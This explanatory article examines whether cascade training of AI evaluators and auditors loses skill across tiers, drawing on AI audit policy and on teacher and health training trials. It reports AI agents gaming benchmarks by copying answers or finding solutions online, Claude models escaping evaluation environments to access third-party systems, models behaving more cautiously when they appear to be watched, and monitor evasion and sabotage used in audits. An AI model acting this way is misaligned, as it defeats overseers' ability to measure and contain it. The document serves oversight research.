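# Whether AI Safety Expertise Degrades When Evaluators and Auditors Are Trained Through Cascades

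## What AI evaluators do and how cascade training works

AI evaluators test advanced AI systems for safety, try to make them misbehave, or check what developers claim about them. Few people do this well, and governments and companies want many more of them. One way to spread a scarce skill is cascade training, also called train-the-trainer, in which experts teach a first group, that group teaches a second, and so on until enough people have learned. Health services and schools have used cascades for decades. A long-standing doubt about the method, which also applies to AI evaluation, is whether the skill degrades as it passes from group to group.

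Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that quickly increasing the number of auditing organisations without losing quality is among the field's most urgent tasks. They warn that auditing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". How much expertise a cascade could lose depends on what the work requires.

### Testing, red-teaming and auditing

In the simplest kind of evaluation, a tester gives an AI system a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that can run commands and browse the web by itself, is asked to fix 100 bugs in real software and fixes 60. A script can count the fixes, but an evaluator needs skill to interpret the score, mostly by reading the agent's log, the step-by-step record of what it did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases in which the score alone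 would have been misleading. Some agents looked up later versions of the code in a project's version history, some returned hard-coded answers, and some found the solutions to hacking exercises on blogs.

Scores can also be misleadingly low. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers who see a long run of zeros to suspect a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is weak. Only someone who reads the transcripts can tell which it is. Specialists miss problems too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an official agent for the TAU-bench benchmark had actual test examples among its worked examples, which the evaluators discovered only after they had finished evaluating it.

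Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to red-team shopping assistants, which are chatbots that recommend products. The average rate of successful attacks was 4.0% without AI help and 14.2% when AI agents proposed attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted the reports. Participants often accepted the AI's verdict on what counted as a failure with little change, which is a worry because much of the judgement in red-teaming goes into that decision. Park and colleagues note that whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked and what they will do with it. An invented product specification, for example, does little damage in idle chat but costs money when someone is about to buy.

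A list of known attacks is easy to hand over, but it helps less with weaknesses that appear only after several exchanges. *Reality Check* (2025) describes such weaknesses, and to find them a red-teamer has to notice a half-promising reply and decide where to push next. The paper also distinguishes expert red-teaming from a public kind, in which ordinary users look for failures that experts would not think of, for example across languages and cultures. The public kind needs no rare skill, so the case for a cascade concerns expert red-teaming.

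An audit is an independent check of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did something similar when it reviewed one section of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's reviewers had access to non-public material from the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A checklist could have confirmed that the section named a risk and gave reasons, but not whether the reasons were good enough. METR acted as a third-party assessor, which is a person or firm outside the developer that carries out evaluations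 or audits.

Written procedures help. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report, which they tried on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a private firm's tool for tagging documents. They designed these materials for people who are already experts in auditing, assurance or governance. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and to change the scope if they find something unexpected. A trainer can pass on the standard process in a manual, but knowing when the process has missed something is harder to write down and is the part of the job most at risk in a cascade.

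### A method from wartime factories

Gask, Coupe and Green (2019), in *An evaluation of the implementation of cascade training for suicide prevention*, describe cascade training as a series of trainings, each following from the one before. Citing earlier work by Jacobs, they trace its first reported use to Training Within Industry, a US government programme that ran from 1940 to 1945.

The programme's staff first worked as consultants to war plants. *The Roots of Lean*, by Huntzinger, recounts how requests for help soon exceeded what the available people could handle. The leaders then switched to a cascade and concentrated on supervisors, many of them new to the job. They called their approach the multiplier principle: "Develop a standard method, then train the people who will train other people".

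The War Manpower Commission's *Management and Skilled Supervision* (1944) describes how the programme took one week to prepare a trainer from the plant's own staff. That trainer then taught supervisors in groups of ten, over five two-hour sessions. The first session explained a four-step method, and the supervisors spent the other eight hours practising it on problems of their own. In the Job Instruction course, they practised teaching a new worker to do a job. Skill therefore passed from the programme's staff to a plant trainer, then to a supervisor, and then to a worker.

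To keep the teaching uniform, the programme gave trainers manuals that specified what to do, what to stress and even what to write on the blackboard. The manuals were laid out so that trainers could read them from up to five feet away. According to Huntzinger, trainers who departed from the manual could lose their licence to teach. The service had issued 1,750,650 certificates across five courses by the time it closed in September 1945. The number of people trained was probably lower, because a supervisor could earn more than one certificate.

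The training seems to have helped. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) compared firms that received it with firms that applied but did not receive it. Sales at the trained firms were 5.3% higher within a year, 21.7% higher at the peak in the eighth year, and still 16% higher in the tenth. This is good evidence that a large cascade can teach something useful to the people at its end. But the study measured firms, and nobody tested the trainers against the people who had taught them, so we don't know how much skill was lost at each step. The courses also taught basic material that the designers had chosen because it was easy to learn.

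### Terms for describing a cascade

A tier is one step in a cascade, counted from the original experts. The people the experts teach in person are tier 1, the people tier 1 teaches are tier 2, and so on down. A generation is a cohort trained in the same period, so a later generation is not necessarily a lower tier. If the experts teach one course in 2026 and another in 2028, the 2028 class is a later generation, but both classes are tier 1.

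Fidelity is how closely a trained person's work matches the method as its developers intended. It combines adherence (doing the prescribed things) with competence (doing them well). An evaluator who opens every log the protocol requires but skims past a copied answer has adhered to the method without applying it competently.

Adherence is much easier to count than competence. In the Scottish suicide-prevention programme that Gask and colleagues studied, 97 local facilitators had four days of preparation each and went on to train 1,155 people in 148 group sessions. Eighteen of those sessions covered only two of the course's four modules. The course allowed this, but the people in those sessions missed half the material. Competence here means how well the facilitators ran the role-play and video feedback central to the course, which a register of sessions doesn't record. Gask and colleagues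 interviewed facilitators, participants and managers but did not test anyone's skill.

Reach is the share of the intended people who receive the training. Retention is how much of a trained skill remains after months or years. Drift is gradual movement away from the method or scoring standard after training, and it can affect even someone who practises every day. After fifty audits, an evaluator who has forgotten nothing may still pass answers they would have failed in the first week. The usual defence is calibration, which keeps different assessors' scores in agreement with a common reference. For example, an institute might have all its evaluators grade the same ten transcripts every quarter and compare their grades with those of its experts.

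Studies of training use different tests, so researchers often convert the results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it.

### Three ways to lose quality

An invented example shows how these quantities interact. Two experts who are good at reading agent logs train four people, who form tier 1. Each of the four is supposed to train three more, making 12 people in tier 2, and each of those is supposed to train another three, making 36 in tier 3. The goal is for all 36 to be able to read a log properly.

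One of the four people in tier 1 changes jobs before teaching anyone, which removes three people from tier 2 and the nine they would have taught from tier 3. One of the nine trainers left in tier 2 never finds the time to run a course, so tier 3 loses three more people. Tier 3 now has 24 members, although nobody has taught anything badly so far.

Eight people in tier 2 do run courses. Two of them are in a hurry and replace the practice on real logs with slides. Their six trainees finish the course unable to spot a copied answer, while the other 18 trainees can spot one about as well as the experts.

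A year later, six of those 18 no longer do the work to standard. Four have moved to jobs that don't require them to read logs. The other two haven't opened a log in months and have lost the skill.

| Tier 3 of the invented cascade | People |
|---|---|
| Planned | 36 |
| Received the training | 24 |
| Up to standard on the last day of the course | 18 |
| Still doing the work to standard a year later | 12 |

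The cascade has delivered a third of what its planners wanted, and the cause matters more than the total. An examiner who tested the class on its last day would find that 18 of 24 people passed, or 75%, but would miss the 12 who never came and the six who would later stop. Only the six who sat through slides lost out because skill was lost between tiers. Extra trainers would have helped the 12 who missed the course, but not those six. A study can therefore find that a cascade failed without showing that its teaching got worse from tier to tier. Even when a study finds good teaching at every tier, the cascade may have missed most of its audience.

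Real programmes run into each of these losses. Bianchi and Giorcelli found that 48% of the 11,575 firms that applied to Training Within Industry received no training. Money and staff were short, and each instructor could teach only one course and served only one area. Gask and colleagues say it is well known that each retransmission of a message makes dilution or misunderstanding more likely. In 1944, the War Manpower Commission held that training produced results only when supervisors used it daily, and its representatives helped plants set up procedures to keep them using it after the course.

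### Direct evidence on AI evaluators

No published study appears to have measured AI evaluators' skill at each tier of a training cascade. The closest work is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which found that 25 auditors of varying experience did not reliably tell sabotaged research from honest research. It did not track how the auditors had learned their skills.

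The gap is unsurprising because the profession is young. Kim and colleagues describe standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as still nascent, so there are few cohorts to compare. Basic records would help, and *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state the auditors' expertise, accreditation and any training for that particular evaluation. If reports also named the trainers, researchers could place each auditor in a tier of the cascade and give every tier the same test. For now, the case for or against cascades in AI evaluation rests on comparison with other fields, mainly health care and education, where researchers have measured what trainees could do after the experts left.

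## The demand for AI evaluators and the plans to train more

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They agreed on the date with the Trump administration's AI task force, and the White House published it on 3 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Nobody can train an auditor from nothing in the four weeks that left, so the companies will have to choose among people who already do similar work. The case for training more people is that governments and other companies may later compete for the same skills.

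### The White House accord

The promise goes back to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and senior executives signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

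The accord singles out models that hack into other systems. Mascellino links this to recent incidents, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed third parties' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. Because such incidents can begin in a test, evaluators have to know how to contain a model as well as measure it, and a trainee who has learned only to measure could do damage.

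Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outside scrutiny, under which each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". On a plain reading, the auditor or evaluator checks the company's safeguards and need not test the model.

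Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm when an agent tries to reach an outside system. One auditor might confirm that the monitor is on, sample old alarms and check that staff followed them up. Another might have an agent try to evade the monitor and see whether the alarm sounds. Either would fulfil the commitment. Many people at accounting and cybersecurity firms could already do the first audit, but far fewer could get an agent past a good monitor.

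The December announcement makes the job less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the outside auditor's task is "to monitor model safety". That sounds like continuous work on the model itself, whereas an assessment of controls could be a yearly visit.

The accord also leaves open who may carry out assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. The complaint is still fair, since the clause on outside scrutiny calls for independence but sets no test of skill.

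The timetable is awkward too. An audit needs criteria, but the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their controls, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing.

A company that hired a weak auditor would face no penalty under the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that AI models are very complex and that it is hard to get anyone from outside to examine them, which fairly describes the shortage. The signatories accept that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. If that happened, demand for auditors could spread well beyond six companies, and legislators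 would have to decide what an auditor must be able to do.

### Demand from laws and governments

Some of the demand is for evaluators inside government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) a year after it passed. Under the act, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois.

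This kind of verification requires officials who can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, much as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's risk report. They must also decide which reported AI incidents are serious. Ziosi concludes that California, the state that went first, will still need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

Federal policy adds time pressure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that an order signed in June 2026 gives the US government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Fortune (2026) described the directive as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

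A shorter testing window requires more testers. If a thorough examination takes 360 days of one person's work, four people working every day can finish it in 90 days, but finishing in 30 days takes 12 people. In practice it could take more than 12, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. Several releases in the same month would multiply the number of testers needed.

The most demanding proposal came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. On 12 September 2026 he called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that they had done so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings.

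Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators between companies every few months would be one remedy, but it takes more people because each newcomer needs time to learn how a company works. Even without rotation, an evaluator who works full-time in one company can't assess another.

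Business demand could be larger still. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, so the market covers much more than tests of the most advanced models. The forecast assumes that the UK removes barriers to AI adoption, and the government that made it is keen to promote the industry.

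Taken at face value, it implies growth of about 30% a year. If the workforce grew at that rate and nobody left, more than half of its members would always have less than three years' experience. Many of the people available to train newcomers would then be fairly new themselves, whether or not anyone had planned a cascade.

### How many people can do the work

The roadmap estimates that the UK's AI assurance sector employs 12,500 people, but that figure is little help in estimating how many of them could red-team an advanced model or judge a developer's safety case. The number of firms is also uncertain. The roadmap's foreword mentions more than 524 companies operating in the market, while its introduction estimates 161 UK-based assurance firms.

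The total number of staff is a poor measure because the work combines different jobs. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. A firm with 200 experienced auditors but nobody who can read an agent's log would be unable to do much of the work.

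Chiodo sets a stricter standard, arguing that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team. If a company has specialists in training data, security and deployment, the auditors need all of them too, because they can't audit the work of any role they lack. By that standard, auditing six companies could occupy a large share of the best people. A single audit firm could win several of the contracts, but it would need enough specialists to serve them all.

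UK assurance providers told the government that they already struggled to find people with the full range of skills, which may include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Smaller firms had particular trouble attracting and keeping staff. According to the roadmap, nobody has settled which combination of skills an assurance professional needs, and this makes the shortage hard to measure and to fix.

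Government testing centres are an obvious but imperfect source of experts for the top of a cascade. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, so its staff could teach assessors how to test advanced models, but an auditor of hiring software would also need other teachers. The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. Those concerns could extend to assessors trained by CAISSI, especially if the training covered which risks are acceptable.

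Experts also change jobs. Ziosi wrote *Trust but Verify* with 12 other people, and five of the 13 had a new employer by the time it came out. One had gone to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services. This small group of policy specialists is weak evidence of turnover among people who test models. But if trainers in a cascade changed jobs as often, their planned trainees would need another teacher.

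### The UK plan for a new profession

The UK government wants to make AI assurance a recognised profession. Its September 2025 roadmap assigns the first steps to a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that already oversee standards and quality in other industries. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and map the information that assessors need from the companies they examine.

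After that, it can work towards a scheme for certifying or registering individuals, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The scheme would follow the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common framework for judging people's competence in cybersecurity and its specialisms. The government also considered certifying assessors' methods or accrediting their firms, but thought the market was too young for either to bring its full benefits.

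The plan contains no course, final test or target number of assessors. The government intends to finish the skills framework first, then look at which courses exist and decide whether to invest in more. This order makes sense, because a course designed before anyone has agreed on the skills might teach the wrong ones, but it means the roadmap can't relieve the shortage quickly. The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which pays for new assurance tools and methods rather than training.

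In the roadmap's terms, certification lets a person develop expertise in a subject, and the government can require that accredited trainers deliver it. Registration is an assessment of a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. A certification scheme would become a cascade if experts prepared the trainers, who then taught the candidates. Registration involves no teaching, but if candidates from every tier of a cascade took the same assessment, their results could show what expertise had been lost.

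The roadmap acknowledges that either scheme would depend on good courses becoming more widely available. Employers can use certificates to identify competent people, but certification doesn't train more of them. If training stayed scarce, a strict scheme would certify few people, while a lenient one would hide the shortage by certifying people who weren't ready.

### The training that exists now

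For the roadmap, the government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to study the skills that AI auditors need. They found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because available courses offer auditors little practical help and the relevant ones are expensive. They also found that people in governance roles need more leadership and strategy skills, while people in technical roles need deeper knowledge of complex systems. All auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

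A single course is unlikely to cover all of this. The roadmap lists several that cover part of it, including an AI governance certificate from the privacy association IAPP, a hands-on AI course for internal auditors, and a certificate in building AI ethically from BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. Graduates of these courses appear to go on to do the job, without being expected to teach the next class. The government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues any of them.

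Firms can also split the work so that fewer people need every skill. Desai welcomes a joint offering from AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. An accountant can examine the controls while someone else tests the agents by attacking them. Each still needs to know enough about the other's work to notice anything that neither has checked.

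In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that pairs assurance providers with organisations using generative AI. The providers test real systems, which gives them practical experience that classroom courses often lack. The pilot is meant to turn emerging testing practice into shared norms, and any training is a by-product.

| Route | Who teaches | Final test | Cascade? |
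|---|---|---|---|
| Possible UK certification | Trainers, perhaps accredited | Not yet designed | Yes, if experts prepare the trainers |
| Possible UK registration | Nobody | Assessment against a professional standard | No |
| Existing certificates in related fields | Course providers | Depends on the provider | Apparently not |
| In-house training | Usually colleagues | Depends on the firm | Yes, once trainees teach later recruits |

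The roadmap gives no graduate numbers or pass rates for any of these routes, and no measure of what people could do months after training.

In-house training is probably the closest thing to a cascade today, though nobody designed it as one. For example, an experienced evaluator might leave a government institute to start a firm and train the first three recruits in person. Two years later the founder is busy with clients, so those three train the next nine. One of the nine then leaves to set up a competitor and trains its staff. Those staff are in tier 3, but they and the developers who hire them may not know it.

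Training can also go out of date. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

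An evaluator trained on the older models might have learned to search the reasoning for signs of recognition and to feel reassured when they found none. That lesson could pass through three tiers unchanged and still mislead everyone who used it on a newer model.

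## The case that skill is lost at each tier

Critics of cascades expect a lesson to shrink or change as it passes from one group to the next, a problem usually called dilution. In a 2000 article, David Hayes, who writes about training English teachers, described the worry that "less and less is understood the further one goes down the cascade" (quoted in Sponge ELT's 2022 blog post *Article Notes*). The British Council toolkit *Train the Trainers & Cascade Models* says that dilution comes up throughout the literature and gets worse as the number of levels grows.

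Hayes thought that a well-run cascade could avoid the problem. Some later critics think that no cascade can.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which works on training in global health, has turned the argument into a formula. In *Why does cascade training fail?* (2024), Sadki writes:

Kₙ = K × αⁿ

Here K is what the expert knows, n is the tier, and α is the share of knowledge that survives each step. (Sadki describes α as the percentage lost, but the formula works only if it is the share kept.) If 90% survives each step, tier 1 has 90% of the expert's knowledge, tier 2 has 81% and tier 3 has 73%. If only 70% survives, tier 3 has 34%. A loss that seems tolerable at one step could therefore be serious by tier 3.

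How much the loss matters depends on α, which Sadki does not estimate. If α were 98%, tier 3 would keep 94% of the expert's knowledge, and few planners would be concerned.

The formula also leaves out what trainees learn from sources other than their trainer. Training Within Industry gave all its trainers the same manuals, and an AI safety institute could give every class the same agent logs with the experts' verdicts attached. Trainees could then learn things from the logs that their trainer had forgotten. Some might also have tested newer models than their trainer had, and end up knowing more.

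In *5 surprising insights from the science of successful learning* (2026), Sadki says that loss at every level is inevitable and that only peer learning networks can grow without losing quality. The formula includes this loss as an assumption, so it can't establish the first claim. Sadki supports the second claim with *Calculating the relative effectiveness of expert coaching, peer learning, and cascade training*, which rates methods on criteria such as scalability and takes a weighted average, so the result depends on the chosen ratings and weights.

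Sadki also has a stake in the answer. The Geneva Learning Foundation promotes digital peer learning, which *The great technical assistance disruption* (2025) presents as a cheaper and better alternative to outside experts. The criticism of cascades may still be sound, but this conflict of interest is a reason to check it against data.

### How a tier could lose skill

Sadki's reasons for the loss are more useful than the formula. One is misunderstanding, as in the children's game of telephone. For example, a trainer might learn that a long run of zeros may mean a task is broken, but only half remember this and teach that it always does. The next class would then throw out results that correctly showed a model to be weak.

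Trainers can also leave out whole subjects. The US government's Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) used a cascade for training related to school textbooks. It considered the master trainers' training largely successful, but only one subject, how to use the textbooks, seemed to reach more schools and teachers. MCC warned that a cascade without enough momentum and capacity could become a "trickle approach".

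Courses also get shorter. The World Health Organization's method for managing childhood illness originally had an 11-day course for health workers who see sick children up to the age of five, with at least 30% of the time spent on clinical sessions. *Improving health worker performance* reports that many countries shortened the course to cut costs and return staff to their clinics sooner. A systematic review suggested that the full course was somewhat more effective, although it was unclear by how much. The example shows that cost pressure can shorten training, but not that a lower tier did worse than a higher one, since these countries changed the course itself.

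The pressure to shorten training is probably strongest at the bottom of a cascade. *Scaling teacher training in Sierra Leone* describes a cascade in which an expert trained 30 master trainers, who trained 300 trainers, who trained 12,500 primary teachers. Cutting one day from the teachers' course would have saved 12,500 working days, compared with 30 for the master trainers' course. The teachers did get seven days, but a ministry short of money would have had the most to gain from shortening their course.

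Lower tiers also get less expert feedback. Sadki points out that only the first tier hears from an expert, and that later trainers may not know enough to correct subtle mistakes. In AI evaluation, if a trainee reads a log and misses a copied answer, a trainer who also missed it will mark the work as correct, and both will become more confident.

The Global Partnership for Education's *A Tale of Two Teachers* notes that the first tier often consists of the most experienced and skilled teachers, who get the best instruction, usually from national or international experts. This is unfair to the teachers who most need good instruction, because they get the weakest. An AI institute would also be tempted to put its strongest evaluators in tier 1, because they learn fastest.

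Those strong evaluators may still be poor teachers. Someone who can tell that an agent's log looks wrong may be unable to explain why. Sadki notes that the first people to receive training are not necessarily the best at passing it on, and the British Council's toolkit stresses the selection and performance of trainers at each level. Sadki also thinks that responsibility for quality weakens further down the cascade, particularly when nobody is checking.

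*Scaling teacher training in Sierra Leone* summarises a 2016 paper in which Bett says three things make dilution worse: too little skill among the trainers in the middle, neglect of what teachers need, and neglect of local conditions. Only the first is specific to cascades, because a visiting expert who taught the teachers directly could just as easily neglect their needs or local conditions.

### Early studies of supervisors and staff

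Three early mental health studies that looked for dilution directly indicate a "watering down" effect from supervisors to their staff, according to *Protocol for a statewide randomized controlled trial to compare three training models* (Herschell, Kolko and colleagues, 2015). Two used single-subject designs, which follow a few people closely over time. The third was a quasi-experiment, which compares groups without assigning people to them at random. One of the three took place in group homes for adults with severe disabilities, and another concerned a health district's policy on child sexual abuse.

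The remaining study had better results than that summary suggests. In *Pyramidal Staff Training in the Extension of Treatment for Severe Behavior Disorders*, Shore, Iwata and colleagues (1995) worked with two adults with developmental disabilities who hurt themselves or were aggressive or disruptive, and with the staff who cared for them. Staff first learned a new treatment through the institution's usual training, which changed little. The researchers then taught the supervisors to carry out the treatment, interpret the data, and give their staff instruction and feedback. The staff's work improved noticeably and the clients' problem behaviour fell. Results were similar for six more clients with their own staff and supervisors.

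Both accounts can be true, since staff can improve a lot and still end up less skilled than their supervisors. But the relevant comparison for a planner may be with the training staff would otherwise have had, and the cascade did better than that.

A 1982 experiment, which the Behaviorist Book Club's *Practitioner Development* summarises, suggests a narrower kind of loss. Care staff taught residents more correctly after their supervisors received training and daily feedback, but what staff learned about teaching communication did not carry over to teaching movement skills. An AI evaluator might likewise learn to spot cheating on coding tasks but miss it when an agent browses the web. We can't tell from the experiment whether the cascade caused this, because staff taught in person by experts might have had the same difficulty.

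These are small studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, of care work in institutions. They make it plausible that staff end up less skilled than their supervisors, but they are weak evidence for a general rate of loss, let alone one that repeats at every tier.

### The Nepal trial

Much larger trials have tested government programmes for teachers. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Nepal's government ran a course for teachers of mathematics and science in grades 9 and 10. They had to spend ten days at a training centre, where they studied difficult parts of the curriculum and learned to teach them through demonstrations with locally available materials. They then had to do five days of project work at their own schools, including writing ten lesson plans.

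*Why Programs Fail* (Schaffner, Glewwe and Sharma, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 203 schools to the training or to a comparison group and tested nearly 10,000 students. Of its eight estimates of the effect, covering two grades, two subjects and two scoring methods, five were negative. The 95% confidence intervals ruled out average gains above 0.18 SD for all eight, and above 0.10 SD for three. Even a gain of 0.18 SD would move a student only from the median to about the 57th percentile. The researchers lost track of nearly 40% of the students, but the rate was similar in both groups.

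By the end of the trial, only 60% of mathematics teachers and 42% of science teachers in the schools assigned to training had attended the course. Some of the others had joined their school too late, but the main reason was that teachers did not take up the invitation. Some schools refused to release teachers because the course fell on school days and substitutes were hard to find.

Because attendance was low, the trial is better evidence against the programme as a whole than against the teaching at the centres. A rough calculation shows this, assuming that students benefited only if their own teacher attended and that no teachers in the comparison group took the course. An average gain of 0.18 SD across all mathematics students would then mean a gain of 0.30 SD for those whose teachers attended. In science, the same average would mean a gain of 0.43 SD.

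The teaching still had many problems. Of the 13 training centres that Schaffner and colleagues had information on, several used guidelines from earlier courses because they had not received the new ones or did not know they existed. Trainers said they had little time or guidance for preparing the material, and some centres had nobody with enough expertise in mathematics and science. The use of old guidelines is the part of the Nepal case that most resembles dilution, because the new material never reached some of the people who were supposed to teach it. An AI institute could make the same mistake if it revised its red-teaming protocol without telling the trainers.

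Other problems had nothing to do with the trainers. Nearly 40% of the mathematics teachers could not work out the perimeter of a rectangle, so they were poorly prepared for sessions on the surface areas of solid objects. Almost none of the teachers who had attended could name any of the projects they had to choose from. Few had to report to anyone on whether they had changed their teaching. Their students were also behind. More than a fifth of ninth-graders could not divide 6 by 3, and even an excellent course on advanced topics would have done little for them.

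In a longer report, *Evaluation of secondary school teacher training under the School Sector Development Program* (2021), Schaffner and colleagues add that the trainers appear to have had no "training of trainers". Nepal is therefore an odd test of cascades, because the programme seems to have skipped the step in which experts prepare the trainers. Schaffner and colleagues also caution that they measured results after only one year and that the benefits could grow.

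### The Chinese trial

China's national teacher training programme failed more clearly. In *Does Teacher Training Actually Work?*, Loyalka, Popova and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned teachers to receive training alone, training with follow-up, training with an evaluation of how well they had mastered the content, or no training. Neither the training nor the additions improved outcomes for teachers or students, and the estimates were precise enough that a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

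Popova (2021) reports that the course had no effect on teachers' knowledge, their teaching or what their students learned. The course had therefore failed before the teachers returned to their classrooms. If dilution were the whole explanation, we would expect the teachers to have learned something, though less than their trainers knew.

In *Unpacking Teacher Professional Development* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Loyalka and colleagues report that teachers found the content overly theoretical and the delivery too rote and passive, even though official guidelines had reserved about half of the content for teaching skills, with 40% for knowledge and 10% for professional values. Planners who want AI evaluators to practise on real logs should therefore check what happens in the sessions as well as what is on the timetable.

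Evaluating the third group's knowledge did not make these teachers learn more, which suggests that an exam may not make up for a weak course.

### Do the trials show loss between tiers?

Both trials show that a government can train teachers on a large scale with almost no benefit. Neither shows how much skill was lost between tiers, because both compared teachers who were offered training with teachers who were not. Students' scores might have been much the same if an expert had taught every teacher the same dull course. A better test of dilution would randomly assign trainees to an expert or to someone an expert had taught.

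The design of the courses, whoever teaches them, is at least as good an explanation. Schaffner and colleagues found only three earlier rigorous evaluations of government programmes like Nepal's, which bring teachers to a centre and then send them home without lesson plans or later coaching. None of the three found a significant benefit for students.

Popova notes that some teacher training programmes have greatly improved children's reading, while one in Costa Rica left students worse at mathematics, and that results vary more among such programmes than among education programmes in general. Two failures are therefore weak evidence about cascades as a class.

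*The transfer of content knowledge in a cascade model of professional development* tracked what local trainers and then teachers knew, using evidence that emerged as they were mentored. Content knowledge generally passed down the cascade successfully, although some topics needed more training. The mentoring may have filled some gaps, and subject knowledge is probably easier to pass on than judgement. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with Sadki's claim that loss at every level is inevitable.

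### Hayes's defence of cascades

Hayes accepted that dilution happens but denied that it is inevitable, writing that it is "not the cascade model per se which is the problem". He blamed how people run cascades, especially the habit of keeping expertise at the top and lecturing everyone below. He wanted trainees to learn by doing and reflecting, and to adapt the material instead of copying it. He also wanted expertise and responsibility spread through the system, and a cross-section of the people affected to help write the materials.

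His example was a project for primary English teachers in Sri Lanka. Its organisers could not observe and advise every teacher on demand, so they taught trainers and teachers to appraise their own work. That partly answers Sadki's point about feedback, but self-appraisal works only for mistakes that people can recognise. An evaluator who doesn't know what a sabotaged result looks like won't find one by appraising their own work.

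Hayes's advice on adapting the material only partly applies to AI evaluation. A trainer could reasonably swap in examples from local companies or change the order of the sessions. But if each trainer reinterpreted what counts as a successful attack, nobody could compare the results. The organisers in Sierra Leone adopted Hayes's principles and held discussions after each activity, but also gave trainers step-by-step guidelines to limit dilution.

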